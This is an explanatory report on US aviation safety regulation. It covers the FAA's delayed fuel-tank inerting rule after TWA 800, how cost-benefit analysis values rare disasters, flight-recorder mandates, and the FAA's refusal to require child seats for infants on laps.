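The group's inerting specialists estimated that onboard systems would cost even more, at $32.6 billion to $37.3 billion. The FAA estimated that without new action, tank explosions would cost about $2 billion over the same ten years, so every option appeared to cost more than it would save. The group supported a vapor limit for new aircraft designs. For existing airplanes, it recommended more study, especially of ventilation and airport-based inerting.

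In 2000 the FAA set up a second group, co-chaired by employees of Boeing and British Airways, to study inerting alone. About 70 experts spent more than 50,000 hours on the work. According to the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001), vapor in heated center tanks was flammable for 24 to 36 percent of operating time, against 2 to 4 percent for the wing tanks of the same airliners. Inerting would reduce the center tanks' share to roughly that of the wing tanks, or lower. But the group found no system worth its cost. The table gives its worldwide estimates for 2005 to 2020, in present value.

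| System | Cost | Benefit | Cost per $1 of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supplied at the gate, heated center tanks | $10.4 billion | $245 million | $42 |
| Onboard equipment used only on the ground, heated center tanks | $11.6 billion | $219 million | $53 |
| Smaller onboard system used in flight, heated center tanks | $9.9 billion | $257 million | $39 |
| Full onboard system, all tanks | $20.8 billion | $441 million | $47 |

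The benefits were small because tank explosions are rare. The group expected each system to prevent about one explosion worldwide in 16 years. The costs were large. Many existing airplanes had too little spare bleed air, electrical power or room for onboard equipment, and the equipment's parts broke down often. Airport-based inerting needed only simple pipes on the airplane, but it also needed nitrogen supplies and trained staff at airports around the world.

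Nitrogen could also suffocate the people who worked with it. A rough extrapolation from US workplace data suggested 24 to 81 such deaths over the study period, compared with the 132 lives that airport-based inerting might save. The group left these deaths out of its cost-benefit calculation because it lacked the expertise to estimate them with confidence.

The decision not to propose a rule was contentious. Carol Carmody, then acting chairman of the NTSB, told FlightGlobal that the group's own work demonstrated the benefits of inerting and that its conclusion disappointed her. NADA/F's *Fuel Tank Inerting* reports that an organization of air disaster families filed a formal dissent.

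The FAA's member of the group questioned some of its assumptions, especially that the coming rule on ignition sources would prevent 75 percent of explosions. The co-chairs therefore recalculated the costs and benefits of airport-based inerting in the United States, originally estimated at $50 of cost per dollar of benefit. The FAA's *Executive Committee of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Meeting* (2001) reports that this figure fell to $15 if the ignition rule prevented only 25 percent of explosions and inerting needed less labor and fewer airports. It rose to $73 under assumptions less favorable to inerting.

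Most of the improvement came from the ignition assumption. A rule that missed 75 percent of explosions instead of 25 percent would leave three times as many for inerting to prevent, so the estimated benefit rose from $95 million to $282 million. The cost fell by only about a tenth. The critics may well have been right that the group was too optimistic about removing sparks, but even with that error corrected, inerting had to become much cheaper for its benefits to exceed its cost.

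### The search for every spark

The FAA issued its ignition rule, SFAR 88, in May 2001. Two months earlier another empty center tank had exploded, on a Thai Airways 737 parked at a gate in Bangkok, and killed a flight attendant. SFAR 88 gave manufacturers 18 months to search their fuel systems for anything that could ignite vapor and to design corrections. The FAA (2001) justified the rule on the grounds that unforeseen failures and a lack of maintenance instructions could degrade the protections built into a tank.

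The FAA extended the deadlines even for this measure. In December 2002 it gave companies that modify other manufacturers' airplanes more time for their reviews. Its *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) then moved the airlines' deadline for new maintenance programs from December 2004 to December 2008.

The reviews turned up many more possible ignition sources than engineers had expected. Worse, others came to light after manufacturers had finished looking. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) describes several of them:

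- On the Airbus A320, a lightning strike could make the fuel gauge's sensors spark, and a badly installed screw could fall into a pump's electrical windings.
- A Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its center tank and a wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapor. Maintenance workers had left off a cover.
- A fuel pump designed to meet the strictest new standards produced an electrical arc during a certification test.
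- In May 2006 a wing tank exploded on a parked 727 in Bangalore, India. Mechanics had earlier added protective sleeves to the pump wiring to prevent sparks, but the sleeves wore out early.

The FAA concluded that it was unlikely to find and remove every source of ignition. The airlines' trade association disagreed and estimated that SFAR 88 would prevent 90 percent of explosions. Airbus estimated 75 to 90 percent. The FAA used 50 percent, the midpoint of a range from 25 to 75 percent. Nobody had measured this figure, but Sandia National Laboratories, a government research center, considered it reasonable. The ignition sources discovered later are strong evidence against the 90 percent estimate, because several were maintenance or assembly errors, which a design review can easily miss. FlightGlobal commented that preventing ignition would have been the right policy if anyone could guarantee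 success.

### The system that changed the calculation

While the working groups were pricing military-style equipment, FAA researchers tested how much inerting an airliner needed. They found that 12 percent oxygen gave adequate protection against the ignition sources likely in civil aircraft, so a system did not have to lower oxygen to the military's 9 percent. They also found that membranes, which engineers had thought needed much higher pressure, worked well at 10 to 40 pounds per square inch, the pressure at which engines typically supply bleed air. The new design could therefore do without an extra compressor, which had been one of the least reliable parts of military systems.

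FAA engineers unveiled a prototype fuel-tank inerting system in May 2002, according to Aerospace News. The FAA and its partners later flew such systems on a 747, a 737 and an A320. Boeing developed its own version and decided to install it on all its new airliners.

In 2004 the FAA announced that it would require airlines to reduce flammability in existing airplanes too. It promised to publish a proposal by the end of the year but missed that date. AVweb's *NTSB's Push For Safer Airline Fuel Tanks (Still)* reported that airlines opposed the requirement as unnecessary and expensive, at up to $220,000 per aircraft. At that price, the equipment for the roughly 3,200 airplanes the FAA had in mind would have cost about $700 million before running costs, far less than the billions in the earlier studies.

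According to Claims Journal (2005), the NTSB complained in July 2005 that fuel tanks were as flammable as they had been in 1996 and that the FAA had done "almost nothing" about the NTSB's recommendation. The criticism was unfair to the researchers who had built the prototype, but airlines were still flying with the same hot, empty tanks. The FAA published its proposal in November 2005.

The FAA received more than 100 comment letters on the proposal. The airlines' association and Airbus asked the agency to withdraw it, arguing that with SFAR 88 in place the remaining benefit could not justify the cost. Other objections improved the FAA's estimate of the explosion rate. The agency had assumed one explosion per 60 million flight hours in airplanes with heated center tanks. Airlines pointed out that there had been three in 430 million hours, or one per 140 million. Boeing suggested one per 100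 million, because some of the recent safe flying was probably due to repairs made after TWA 800. The FAA accepted Boeing's figure and still concluded that the risk was too high.

### What the 2008 rule required and left out

The final rule, published on July 21, 2008, required either a limit on how much of the time a tank could contain flammable vapor or something, such as foam, that would stop an ignition from becoming an explosion. It did not order airlines to install inerting, but that was the main way to comply. The FAA expected the rule to cover about 2,700 existing Airbus and Boeing airplanes and 2,300 new ones, and estimated that it would prevent one or two accidents over 35 years.

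Most wing tanks needed no changes. Air flowing past an aluminum wing cools the fuel inside, so the vapor is seldom flammable. Some risk remains, since the Bangalore explosion happened in a wing tank.

The FAA also exempted existing cargo airplanes, which can have the same heated tanks but carry few people. New cargo airplanes had to comply, and an airline that converted a passenger airplane with an inerting system to cargo had to keep the system working. The rule did not apply to private operators, and the FAA dropped a planned retrofit of auxiliary fuel tanks. Because many older airplanes had little time left in passenger service, manufacturers did not have to design modifications for those built before 1992, such as the airplane TWA lost, which dated from 1971.

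Airlines had to modify half of their covered airplanes by 2014 and the rest by 2017. They could get an extra year by cooling parked airplanes with air from the terminal where it was available, which reduced the need to run the air-conditioning packs that heated the tank.

### Research or resistance?

John Goglia, a former member of the NTSB, called the delay "unfathomable" in AIN (2011) and asked whether putting a man on the moon had been easier. He wondered whether to blame bureaucracy, industry or a lack of resources, but said he did not know.

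Research explains most of the first six years of the delay. The prototype appeared in May 2002, almost exactly halfway between the crash and the final rule. Before then, airlines could not have bought a practical inerting system, so an order to install one would have meant using heavy equipment that often failed.

But the FAA could have started the research after the Manila explosion in 1990. Finding that 12 percent oxygen was low enough took careful testing but no new invention. In 1998, inerting specialists already knew of tests in which 10 or 11 percent usually protected a tank as well as 9 percent did. The FAA had little reason to look for a cheaper way to inert a tank while it believed that preventing ignition was enough.

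Research explains less of the delay in the second six years. Engineers still had to turn the prototype into certified equipment and test it in airline service. But the FAA took three and a half years to go from the prototype to a proposal, and another two years and eight months to issue the rule. Airlines fought the requirement for much of that time, and the draft also had to clear government review. These causes are hard to separate because the airlines objected mainly to the cost, which the FAA had to address in its economic analysis whether or not they objected.

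The nine years allowed for the retrofit added more delay than either half of the twelve-year rulemaking. Boeing missed its 2010 deadline for giving airlines instructions, and the FAA proposed a $13.57 million penalty, according to Newsday's *Flight 800 fixes still needed*. Airlines then warned that they could not meet the 2014 and 2017 deadlines without Boeing's parts and instructions. Lam reported in *Airlines won't have fueltank safety devices installed in time* that the FAA refused to give them more time.

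### Since the deadline

The public evidence that airlines finished the retrofit is indirect. FAA regulations forbid an airline to carry passengers in an unmodified airplane of the listed models after the deadline for its whole fleet. These models include the Boeing 737, 747 and 777 and the Airbus A320 and A330. An airline that had not finished would have had to ground its unmodified airplanes, move them to cargo or break the law. The NTSB's *Explosive Mixtures in Fuel Tanks on Transport Category Aircraft* lists the problem as resolved on the basis of the FAA's publication of the rule, but gives no count of modified airplanes.

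There are no publicly known tank explosions on airliners equipped under the rule, but that is weak evidence that inerting works. The FAA had forecast four explosions on US airplanes in 35 years without any new measures. If SFAR 88 prevented half of those, there would still be about one every 17 years. At that rate, there would be about a 60 percent chance of no explosions in the nine years after 2017 even if airlines had never installed the equipment. The FAA's laboratory and flight tests are better evidence, because they showed that the system keeps oxygen low enough to prevent an explosion.

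## How does cost-benefit analysis weigh a rare disaster?

When the FAA adopted the fuel-tank rule in 2008, it estimated that the rule would cost $1,012 million and bring $657 million in benefits. The law allowed the agency to adopt the rule anyway. But similar calculations have stopped other safety rules, and critics say that this kind of analysis makes the FAA wait for accidents before it acts.

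To estimate the benefit of preventing a rare disaster, analysts multiply the number of accidents they expect without the rule by the share the rule would prevent and by the loss in each accident. For a year that lies *t* years ahead, the present value of the benefit is

*H* × *p* × *s* × *L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *H* is the number of hours the affected aircraft will fly that year, *p* is the chance of an accident per hour, *s* is the share of accidents the rule would prevent, *L* is the loss per accident in dollars, and *r* is the discount rate. Analysts add the results for all years and compare the total with the cost of compliance, discounted the same way.

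The estimate of *p*, the probability of an accident, is usually the weakest part of the analysis. Doubling *p* doubles the calculated benefit, yet analysts may have only three accidents, or none, in several hundred million flight hours to estimate it from.

### What the law requires

President Reagan's 1981 order on regulation barred agencies from acting unless the benefits to society would "outweigh" the costs. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993 and still in force, requires only a "reasoned determination" that the benefits "justify" the costs, and it states that some of both are hard to quantify. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) notes that a 2011 order reaffirmed this test and let agencies consider values they cannot measure, such as fairness and human dignity. An agency can therefore adopt a rule whose measured benefits fall short of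 its costs, if it can explain why. The executive orders impose the most requirements on costly rules, but the Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* extends the requirement for an economic analysis to every rule the department proposes or issues.

Congress can order a safety rule without exempting it from cost-benefit analysis. In 2010 it told the FAA to write new rest rules for pilots, based on the best available science. The FAA's 2012 rule left out cargo pilots because the agency judged that covering them would cost far more than it was worth. A corrected analysis in 2014 put the cost at $452 million and the benefits at $3 million to $10 million, and the FAA kept the exclusion. A pilots' union sued, arguing that Congress had listed twelve factors for the FAA to consider and that cost was not one of them. The D.C. Circuit sided with the FAA in *Independent Pilots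 Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016). It reasoned that the list ended with any other matters the FAA's head considered appropriate, and that agencies may weigh costs unless Congress clearly forbids it. The court deferred to the FAA's reading of the law, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024, so a similar case might be harder for the FAA to win today.

The Department of Transportation also sets the value of a statistical life. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates yearly, lists $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012. Under White House guidance from 2003, agencies should show results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration replaced that guidance in 2023 and lowered the rates, which makes distant benefits look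 larger, as Legis1 explains. President Trump restored the 2003 version in January 2025.

President Trump's Executive Order 14192, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose or issue a new one, and to offset the new one's cost. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) describes this as an escalation of an earlier offset rule. According to *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, adds up costs and cost savings across rules but leaves out benefits such as lives saved. A safety rule with benefits worth ten times its cost would therefore still count as a cost that the agency had to offset.

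The 2025 order exempts regulations that the law requires. Congress often passes safety laws after crashes, so the exemption may make it easier to issue a rule after a disaster than before one.

### The inerting rule, step by step

The FAA began with the airplanes most at risk, those with heated center fuel tanks. It expected the passenger airplanes among them to fly 364 million hours between 2008 and 2042, with one explosion per 100 million hours if nothing was done. It then assumed that SFAR 88, the 2001 rule on ignition sources, would prevent half of the explosions. Because airlines would need years to install the equipment, the FAA estimated that equipped airplanes would fly 303 million of those hours.

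364 million / 100 million = 3.64 explosions with no measures

3.64 × 0.5 = 1.82 explosions after SFAR 88

1.82 × (303 / 364) = 1.52 explosions prevented by inerting

At the last step, the rule's text mistakenly puts the equipped airplanes' share of the hours at 77 percent. The FAA's table of hours gives 83 percent, and only that share produces 1.52.

To estimate the loss per accident, the FAA assumed that an explosion in flight would kill 142 people on average. At $5.5 million per life, those deaths came to $781 million, and the airplane and other direct losses raised the total to $841 million. An explosion on the ground would kill 14 people and cost $115 million. The FAA expected 80 percent of explosions to happen in flight, so the average direct loss was $696 million. It added $292 million for passengers who would avoid flying in the months after a crash, drawing on a study of air travel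 in Taiwan.

Each explosion would therefore cost society about $1 billion, and preventing 1.52 of them would be worth about $1.5 billion. But on average those explosions were more than a decade away, so discounting at 7 percent cut the benefit to $657 million.

New passenger airplanes accounted for $539 million of the $1,012 million in costs, retrofits for $436 million and new cargo airplanes for $37 million. Buying and installing the equipment was about half of the expense. The system adds weight and draws air from the engines, so the airplane burns more fuel, and the modules that separate nitrogen from air wear out after about 27,000 flight hours.

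The rule's costs came to about $1.54 for each dollar of benefit. In 2001 the industry-government group had estimated $39 per dollar of benefit for a small onboard system used in flight, but that estimate covered the world's airlines and assumed SFAR 88 would achieve more.

The FAA also calculated that preventing one death would cost $8 million on new passenger airplanes, $11 million on existing ones, and $17 billion on new cargo airplanes, which carry about two people. Most of the cargo figure comes from discounting. The FAA placed the typical cargo explosion around 2060, and at a 7 percent annual discount rate, preventing a death fifty years from now counts for about a thirtieth as much as preventing one today. Without discounting, the cost would still be about $600 million per death prevented. The FAA included new cargo airplanes in the rule anyway.

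### Changing the assumptions

The FAA repeated the calculation with different values for its most disputed assumptions. The table gives the rule's net benefit, in millions of 2007 dollars, for each combination.

| Discount rate | Value of a prevented death | SFAR 88 prevents 25% | SFAR 88 prevents 50% | SFAR 88 prevents 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $3 million | −308 | −543 | −777 |
| 7% | $5.5 million | −23 | −355 | −682 |
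| 7% | $8 million | +230 | −184 | −598 |
| 3% | $3 million | −246 | −667 | −1,088 |
| 3% | $5.5 million | +149 | −368 | −992 |
| 3% | $8 million | +642 | −75 | −792 |

The benefits exceed the costs in only three of the 18 cases, and all three assume that SFAR 88 would prevent just a quarter of explosions. That share, which had not been measured, affected the results more than anything else in the table. The discount rate had little effect in the central case because much of the cost, such as fuel and replacement parts, also lay decades ahead.

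The value of a life was also disputed. American and European airline associations wanted the FAA to use $3 million, the Department of Transportation's traditional figure, while the Environmental Protection Agency used $7 million. The FAA had used $3 million in its 2005 proposal but chose $5.5 million for the final rule. That was close to the $5.8 million that the department adopted in 2008, according to its *Revised Departmental Guidance* (2011).

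Between the proposal and the final rule, the FAA lowered the number of explosions it expected without any measures from 7.67 to 3.7. Its estimate of the benefits still rose, from $495 million to $657 million, because it placed a higher value on life and began counting the loss of air travel.

Extending the table suggests that the rule would break even in the central case, at a 7 percent discount rate, if a life were valued at about $10.7 million. Raising that value from $5.5 million to $8 million adds $171 million in benefits, or about $68 million for each extra million. The break-even value is close to the FAA's estimate that the whole rule would cost about $10 million per death prevented.

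Prices rose by about 55 percent between 2007 and 2025, so $10.7 million in 2007 dollars is about $16.6 million in 2025 dollars, which is more than the current value of $14.2 million. At a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even value is about $8.6 million in 2007 dollars, or $13.4 million in 2025 dollars. If nothing else in the analysis had changed, the rule would now pass at 3 percent and fail at the other standard discount rate.

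### Why the FAA adopted it anyway

The FAA argued that averages are a poor guide to rare events. Its simulations gave a 26 percent chance that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs, though its conclusion put the chance at 23 percent. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration* (2008), a routine review for Congress, repeated the 23 percent figure without comment.

If explosions happen at random and the rule prevents an average of 1.52 over 35 years, there is a 22 percent chance that it prevents none, a 33 percent chance that it prevents one, and a 45 percent chance that it prevents two or more. If losses and timing were average, the rule would have to prevent about 2.3 explosions to pay for itself. But the FAA calculated that preventing a single in-flight explosion by 2012, on an airplane with 190 people aboard, would cover the whole cost.

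This argument is weaker than it looks because the $657 million average already includes the chance of several explosions or an early one, so the FAA could not count that chance again as a separate reason for the rule. The agency also called future explosions "virtually certain", which was fair only if no new measures were taken. Once SFAR 88 had halved the risk, there was about a one-in-six chance that no tank would explode even without inerting.

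The FAA's better argument was that people might at first mistake a midair explosion for a terrorist attack, and that the reaction could ground much of the airline industry. It pointed to August 2006, when British Airways canceled 1,280 flights in about a week after police uncovered a plot. The FAA estimated the cost of such a reaction in an appendix but left it out of the total as too speculative.

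The remaining $355 million gap can also be seen as an insurance premium. Homeowners usually pay more for insurance than their expected loss because they want to avoid ruin. The comparison is imperfect, since a billion-dollar loss would not ruin a country, but the word "justify" allows an agency to make the same choice, within limits. The FAA accepted a rule with measured benefits of 65 cents per dollar of cost. It refused to cover cargo pilots, for whom it estimated in 2014 that the benefits would be at most about two cents per dollar.

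### Does the method require an accident first?

According to The Air Current, cost-benefit analysis has a "structural bias" that gives definite costs more weight than uncertain safety benefits. Former FAA administrator Michael Huerta told the publication, "It's easier when you're looking backwards or you have actual data."

The inerting rule shows the size of this effect. Several airlines and Airbus wanted the FAA to rely on the historical record, in which heated center tanks had exploded three times in 430 million flight hours, once in flight (TWA 800) and twice on the ground. By the FAA's valuations, direct losses were $841 million for TWA 800 and $115 million for each ground explosion, or $1,071 million in total. TWA 800 therefore accounts for almost four-fifths of the estimated losses, and without it the total would be $230 million. An analyst using this method before the crash would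 have found little to justify a rule, although the tanks were just as explosive.

The FAA rejected the method, saying that observing such infrequent events was not a sound way to judge future risk. It instead estimated how much of the time the vapor in a tank could burn during each phase of flight. Boeing's engineering analysis put 80 percent of the risk in the air, and consultants for the U.S. airlines' association put it at 78 percent. With that split, removing TWA 800 from the accident record would lower the estimated loss by only a third. Engineering analysis can therefore greatly reduce the bias toward past accidents, but some bias remained here because the FAA still took its explosion rate from the record.

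A record with no explosions would also have been limited evidence of safety. If the true rate were one explosion per 140 million flight hours, as the airlines calculated, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of flying 430 million hours without one. Analysts who have seen no accidents can reasonably rule out a high rate, but they cannot tell a very low rate from zero.

In 2012, when US airlines had gone 43 months without a fatal crash, Bill Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, told a reporter that this record might be the biggest reason the FAA could not act proactively. In the same story, carried by Claims Journal, transportation secretary Ray LaHood agreed that it was sometimes difficult to justify the cost of new rules when the system was already so safe. But if flying really has become safer, a new rule prevents fewer deaths, and the analysis should reflect that.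 The method is biased only when a danger remains that the good record doesn't reveal.

### Recorders in small aircraft

Flight recorders don't prevent crashes directly, so their benefits are unusually hard to estimate. In November 2005 a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop, iced up and stalled on approach to Moscow, killing all eight people aboard. Other Caravans had crashed in similar conditions, but this one carried recorders because Russia required them. The data showed that the published minimum speeds for flying in ice were too low. According to The Air Current, investigators realized that their conclusions about several earlier crashes were incomplete, and regulators and Cessna promptly acted on the NTSB's urgent recommendations.

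The United States still does not require recorders on most small turbine aircraft. The NTSB recommended them for some of these aircraft in 1978 and told the FAA in 1982 that it had already repeated the request eight times. It asked again in 2013, after it could not determine key facts about a medical helicopter crash in Missouri. The FAA replied that it could not estimate the benefit of the recorders, which would have cost roughly $20,000 per aircraft, or $180 million in all. The NTSB later found that, in the crashes of small turbine aircraft it investigated from 2005 to 2020 in which crew members died, 83 percent of the aircraft had no recording equipment.

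This case supports the charge of bias, but not in its usual form. Small aircraft crash far more often than airliners, so there were many deaths, but the FAA refused because it could not connect them to the missing recorders. Without a recorder, investigators may never identify the hazard behind a crash, and analysts then cannot count its removal as a benefit of the recorder. The method therefore favors hazards that investigators already understand, often because of a fatal accident.

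In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to count as benefits the safety improvements that nobody would have thought of, or known how to make, without recorder data. The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* also argues that operators could prevent crashes by using the data to review how crews fly. After several more fatal accidents, the FAA agreed in 2019 to study a requirement for recorders. Flying's *FAA Responds to NTSB's "Most Wanted" Safety Recommendations* reported that the agency was not considering a mandate and was instead polling operators about voluntary data monitoring. In 2025 a committee of government and industry members was still debating the question.

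### Break-even analysis

When analysts cannot estimate a rule's benefit, they can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the cost. In 2013 the department valued a statistical life at $9.2 million, so $180 million worth of recorders would have been justified by preventing about 20 deaths, or nearly 40 if those deaths were ten years away and the FAA discounted them at 7 percent. A few discoveries like the one in Moscow might have prevented that many, though nobody could have guaranteed it. The calculation would at least have given officials a specific number to debate.

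The FAA has since used this approach for a different recorder rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the final rule for newly built aircraft. The NTSB had asked for 25 hours of recording after a near miss in San Francisco in 2017, when an Air Canada jet descended to 100 feet over airliners waiting on a taxiway. The jet's recorder had recorded over the pilots' conversation before investigators could get it.

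The FAA stated that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits of longer recorders. A longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, or $69.7 million for all the affected aircraft over 20 years. The FAA concluded that preventing five deaths "at any time in the next 20 years" would cover that cost.

That calculation is mistaken because the FAA discounted the costs at 7 percent but did not discount the deaths. With both discounted at that rate, the rule would have to prevent about 10 deaths ten years from now, or about 20 deaths twenty years from now, to justify its cost. The rule may still be worth it, but it would have to prevent more deaths than the FAA's calculation suggested.

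The 2026 rule also shows that the FAA can require a recorder without estimating how many lives it will save. In a 2013 reply, the FAA had told the NTSB that new regulations needed a positive economic result, a stricter test than the one in Executive Order 12866. By 2026, however, longer-duration recorders were cheaper and Congress had already ordered them for airliners. The FAA again left out existing aircraft, for which it estimated the equipment would cost $582 million before discounting. Congress has nevertheless ordered airlines to refit theirs by 2030.

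### Limits, reviews and orders from Congress

Huerta defends the economic test as a necessary limit. He told The Air Current that the public thinks of safety as a yes-or-no question, but that if regulators took that view to its logical extreme, "there would be no aviation industry". There is always another device that might save someone. Without a way to compare them, regulators would have no reason to choose a device that prevents a death for $8 million over one that does so for $17 billion.

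Some critics would keep the cost-benefit test but check its estimates afterward. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House's regulatory review office, and Brian Mannix, a former Environmental Protection Agency official, wrote in 2018 that agencies rarely go back to see whether their estimates were right. Such reviews could quickly improve cost estimates. For the inerting rule, the FAA expected retrofits to cost $110,000 to $250,000 per airplane at first, while Cathay Pacific and an Asian airline association cited $600,000 to $1 million for Airbus models. Airlines' bills could show which estimate was closer. The benefits of preventing rare disasters are much harder to check, because several decades without an explosion could be due to the rule or to luck.

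Congress can also require a rule without weighing its costs against its benefits. After a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, Congress passed a law that required the FAA to write new rest rules for pilots. The law also required airline copilots to hold a certificate that generally takes 1,500 hours of flying to earn. That requirement was not among the 25 new recommendations the NTSB had made after the crash. The FAA found that the extra hours would not meaningfully improve safety and would cost airlines a lot, but it had to carry out the law. Many airlines blame the requirement for a shortage of regional pilots. One of the most prominent critics was Republic Airways, whose chief executive, Bryan Bedford, became head of the FAA in July 2025.

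## Why are infants still allowed to fly on an adult's lap?

Everyone on a US airliner must have a seat and wear a belt during taxiing, takeoff and landing, but an adult may hold a child who "has not reached his or her second birthday". The FAA agrees that a lap is less safe than a child seat, which is usually an ordinary car seat approved for aircraft. For more than three decades, the NTSB has been asking the FAA to require child seats. The FAA has refused mainly because of diversion, which happens when a rule makes flying more expensive and some travelers drive instead. Infants on laps fly free on domestic routes. If parents had to buy them seats, the FAA argues, enough families would drive to cause more deaths on the road than the seats would prevent in the air.

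The tombstone charge fits this case badly. Infants have died whom child seats would have saved, and the FAA still has no rule.

### Three deaths and a withdrawn notice

The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) covers airline accidents from October 1979 to August 2011 and identifies three infants whom a child seat would have saved. In Denver in November 1987, a baby struck a bulkhead when a Continental jet crashed on takeoff. The baby's mother survived, and the only uninjured passenger was another lap baby, six weeks old. At Sioux City in July 1989, parents lost hold of two of the four lap babies on a United DC-10. Another passenger went back into the burning wreck and rescued one, but the other died from the smoke. In Charlotte in July 1994, a baby near the back of a USAir jet died, but everyone else in the last five rows survived.

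In May 1990, ten months after the Sioux City crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to require approved restraints for all children under 40 pounds and 40 inches. It replaced that request with a similar one in May 1995, the same month the FAA sent Congress a report arguing against a requirement. According to Newman, Johnston and Grossman's *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (2003), the FAA estimated that child seats would prevent at most five infant deaths in ten years, but that about 20 percent of families would drive instead of flying, for a net increase of 82 deaths. The NTSB replied that these projections rested on incomplete information. In a later presentation, NTSB staff said that the analysis "drew the wrong conclusions".

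For a while the FAA seemed to change its mind. In August 1996, five weeks after TWA 800 exploded, President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Gore. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) called for a child-restraint rule. In February 1998 the FAA published an advance notice asking for comments, then began drafting a proposal. But in January 2004, according to the NTSB's *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004), the FAA told the Board that it would run an education campaign instead.

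On August 25, 2005, the FAA publicly refused to require child safety seats on aircraft. "If requiring extra airline tickets forces some families to drive," the agency would be putting too many of them at risk, its head, Marion Blakey, said in a press release quoted in Shackelford's *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft*. Mark Rosenker, the NTSB's acting chairman, objected that crews had to stow even the coffee pots for takeoff while infants could go unrestrained. An FAA spokesman answered that a lap child doesn't cause second- or third-degree burns, according to the Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005).

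The next day the FAA withdrew its notice and issued a rule that let parents use more kinds of restraint, including a harness that loops around the back of the child's own seat. In the preamble, the FAA acknowledged that car seats "markedly improve the safety" of small children compared with a lap (FAA, 2005). Although rear-facing seats protected infants well in FAA crash tests published in 1994, none of the eight forward-facing models kept the dummy's head from hitting the seat in front.

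### The FAA's calculation

The FAA updated its case in December 2011, starting with the extra fare. On average, 2.2 paying passengers accompany each infant, so a rule requiring infants to have their own seats would make them buy 3.2 tickets, an increase of 45 percent. A parent flying alone with a baby would pay double.

The FAA expected airlines to carry about 8 million lap infants a year, or 80 million family trips over ten years. It assumed that a third of these families would drive instead on trips under 500 miles. Longer trips are harder to replace by car, so it reduced the share with distance and assumed that nobody would drive more than 1,500 miles, or to places such as Hawaii.

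| One-way distance | Share of air travel | Families assumed to switch | Trips moved to the road in ten years | Vehicle miles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 miles | 22% | 33% | 5.83 million | 2.02 billion |
| 500–749 miles | 15% | 22% | 2.58 million | 1.60 billion |
| 750–999 miles | 18% | 15% | 2.12 million | 1.87 billion |
| 1,000–1,499 miles | 20% | 5% | 0.79 million | 0.90 billion |
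| Total | 74% | | 11.33 million | 6.39 billion |

To estimate how dangerous this driving would be, the FAA combined death rates on rural and urban interstate highways, which gave 11.4 deaths per billion vehicle miles. A family car carries about twice as many people as the average car, so the FAA doubled the rate to 22.8, then lowered it to 21 because passengers are safer than drivers. It cut the rate again, by almost half, on the grounds that parents drive more carefully than most people. Finally, it added a small amount for pedestrians and cyclists, which brought the rate to 11.3 deaths per billion miles.

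6.39 billion miles × 11.3 deaths per billion miles = 72 deaths

The FAA compared those 72 deaths with saving at most one infant every 10 to 15 years. Child seats could have saved three infants in 32 years, but none in the last 17, and airline crashes had become much rarer.

The 11.33 million trips are 14.2 percent of the total, so each percentage point of diversion costs about five lives in ten years. For the road deaths to fall to one, diversion would have to fall to

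14.2% / 72 ≈ 0.2%

or about one family in 500. The FAA observed that its conclusion would hold even if it had overstated the deaths three- or fivefold. On its figures, an overstatement of up to 72-fold would still leave the rule with no net benefit.

### A smaller estimate from outside the FAA

Newman, Johnston and Grossman, three physicians, calculated how many families could drive instead of fly before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented, but did not try to predict how many would.

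They began with the average death rate on US airlines from 1982 to 2001, 27.7 per 100 million passenger boardings, and applied it to 6.5 million infant boardings a year. They assumed that a child seat helps only in crashes that somebody survives, which accounted for 30 percent of deaths. In those crashes they put the risk to a restrained infant at half that of other passengers, and the risk to an unrestrained infant at two and a half times that of a restrained one, or 1.25 times that of other passengers. The number of deaths prevented each year is then

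6.5 million × (27.7 / 100 million) × 0.3 × (1.25 − 0.5) ≈ 0.4

That is four infants in ten years. Different assumptions about how well the seats work gave anything from 0.05 to 1.6 a year.

In Newman and colleagues' central case, the rule would cause a net loss of life if more than 5.4 percent of families switched to driving. This threshold rose to about 13 percent if families drove only 200 extra miles for each flight they gave up, instead of 300, and fell to about 1 percent if parents drove no more safely than the average motorist. The researchers summarized the threshold as 5 to 10 percent and thought it unlikely to exceed 15 percent.

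Their limit of 5 to 10 percent diversion, with four infants saved, implies 0.4 to 0.8 road deaths in ten years for each percentage point of diversion. The FAA's figure of about five is six to thirteen times as high, or about seven times as high in the central case of 5.4 percent. Four assumptions account for the difference.

| Assumption | Newman and colleagues | FAA, 2011 | Effect on road deaths |
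|---|---|---|---|
| Infant flights per year | 6.5 million | 8 million | × 1.2 |
| Extra miles driven per flight given up | 300 | 564 | × 1.9 |
| Deaths per billion vehicle miles | 6.75 | 11.3 | × 1.7 |
| Risk of flying that the family avoids | Subtracted | Ignored | × 1.8 |

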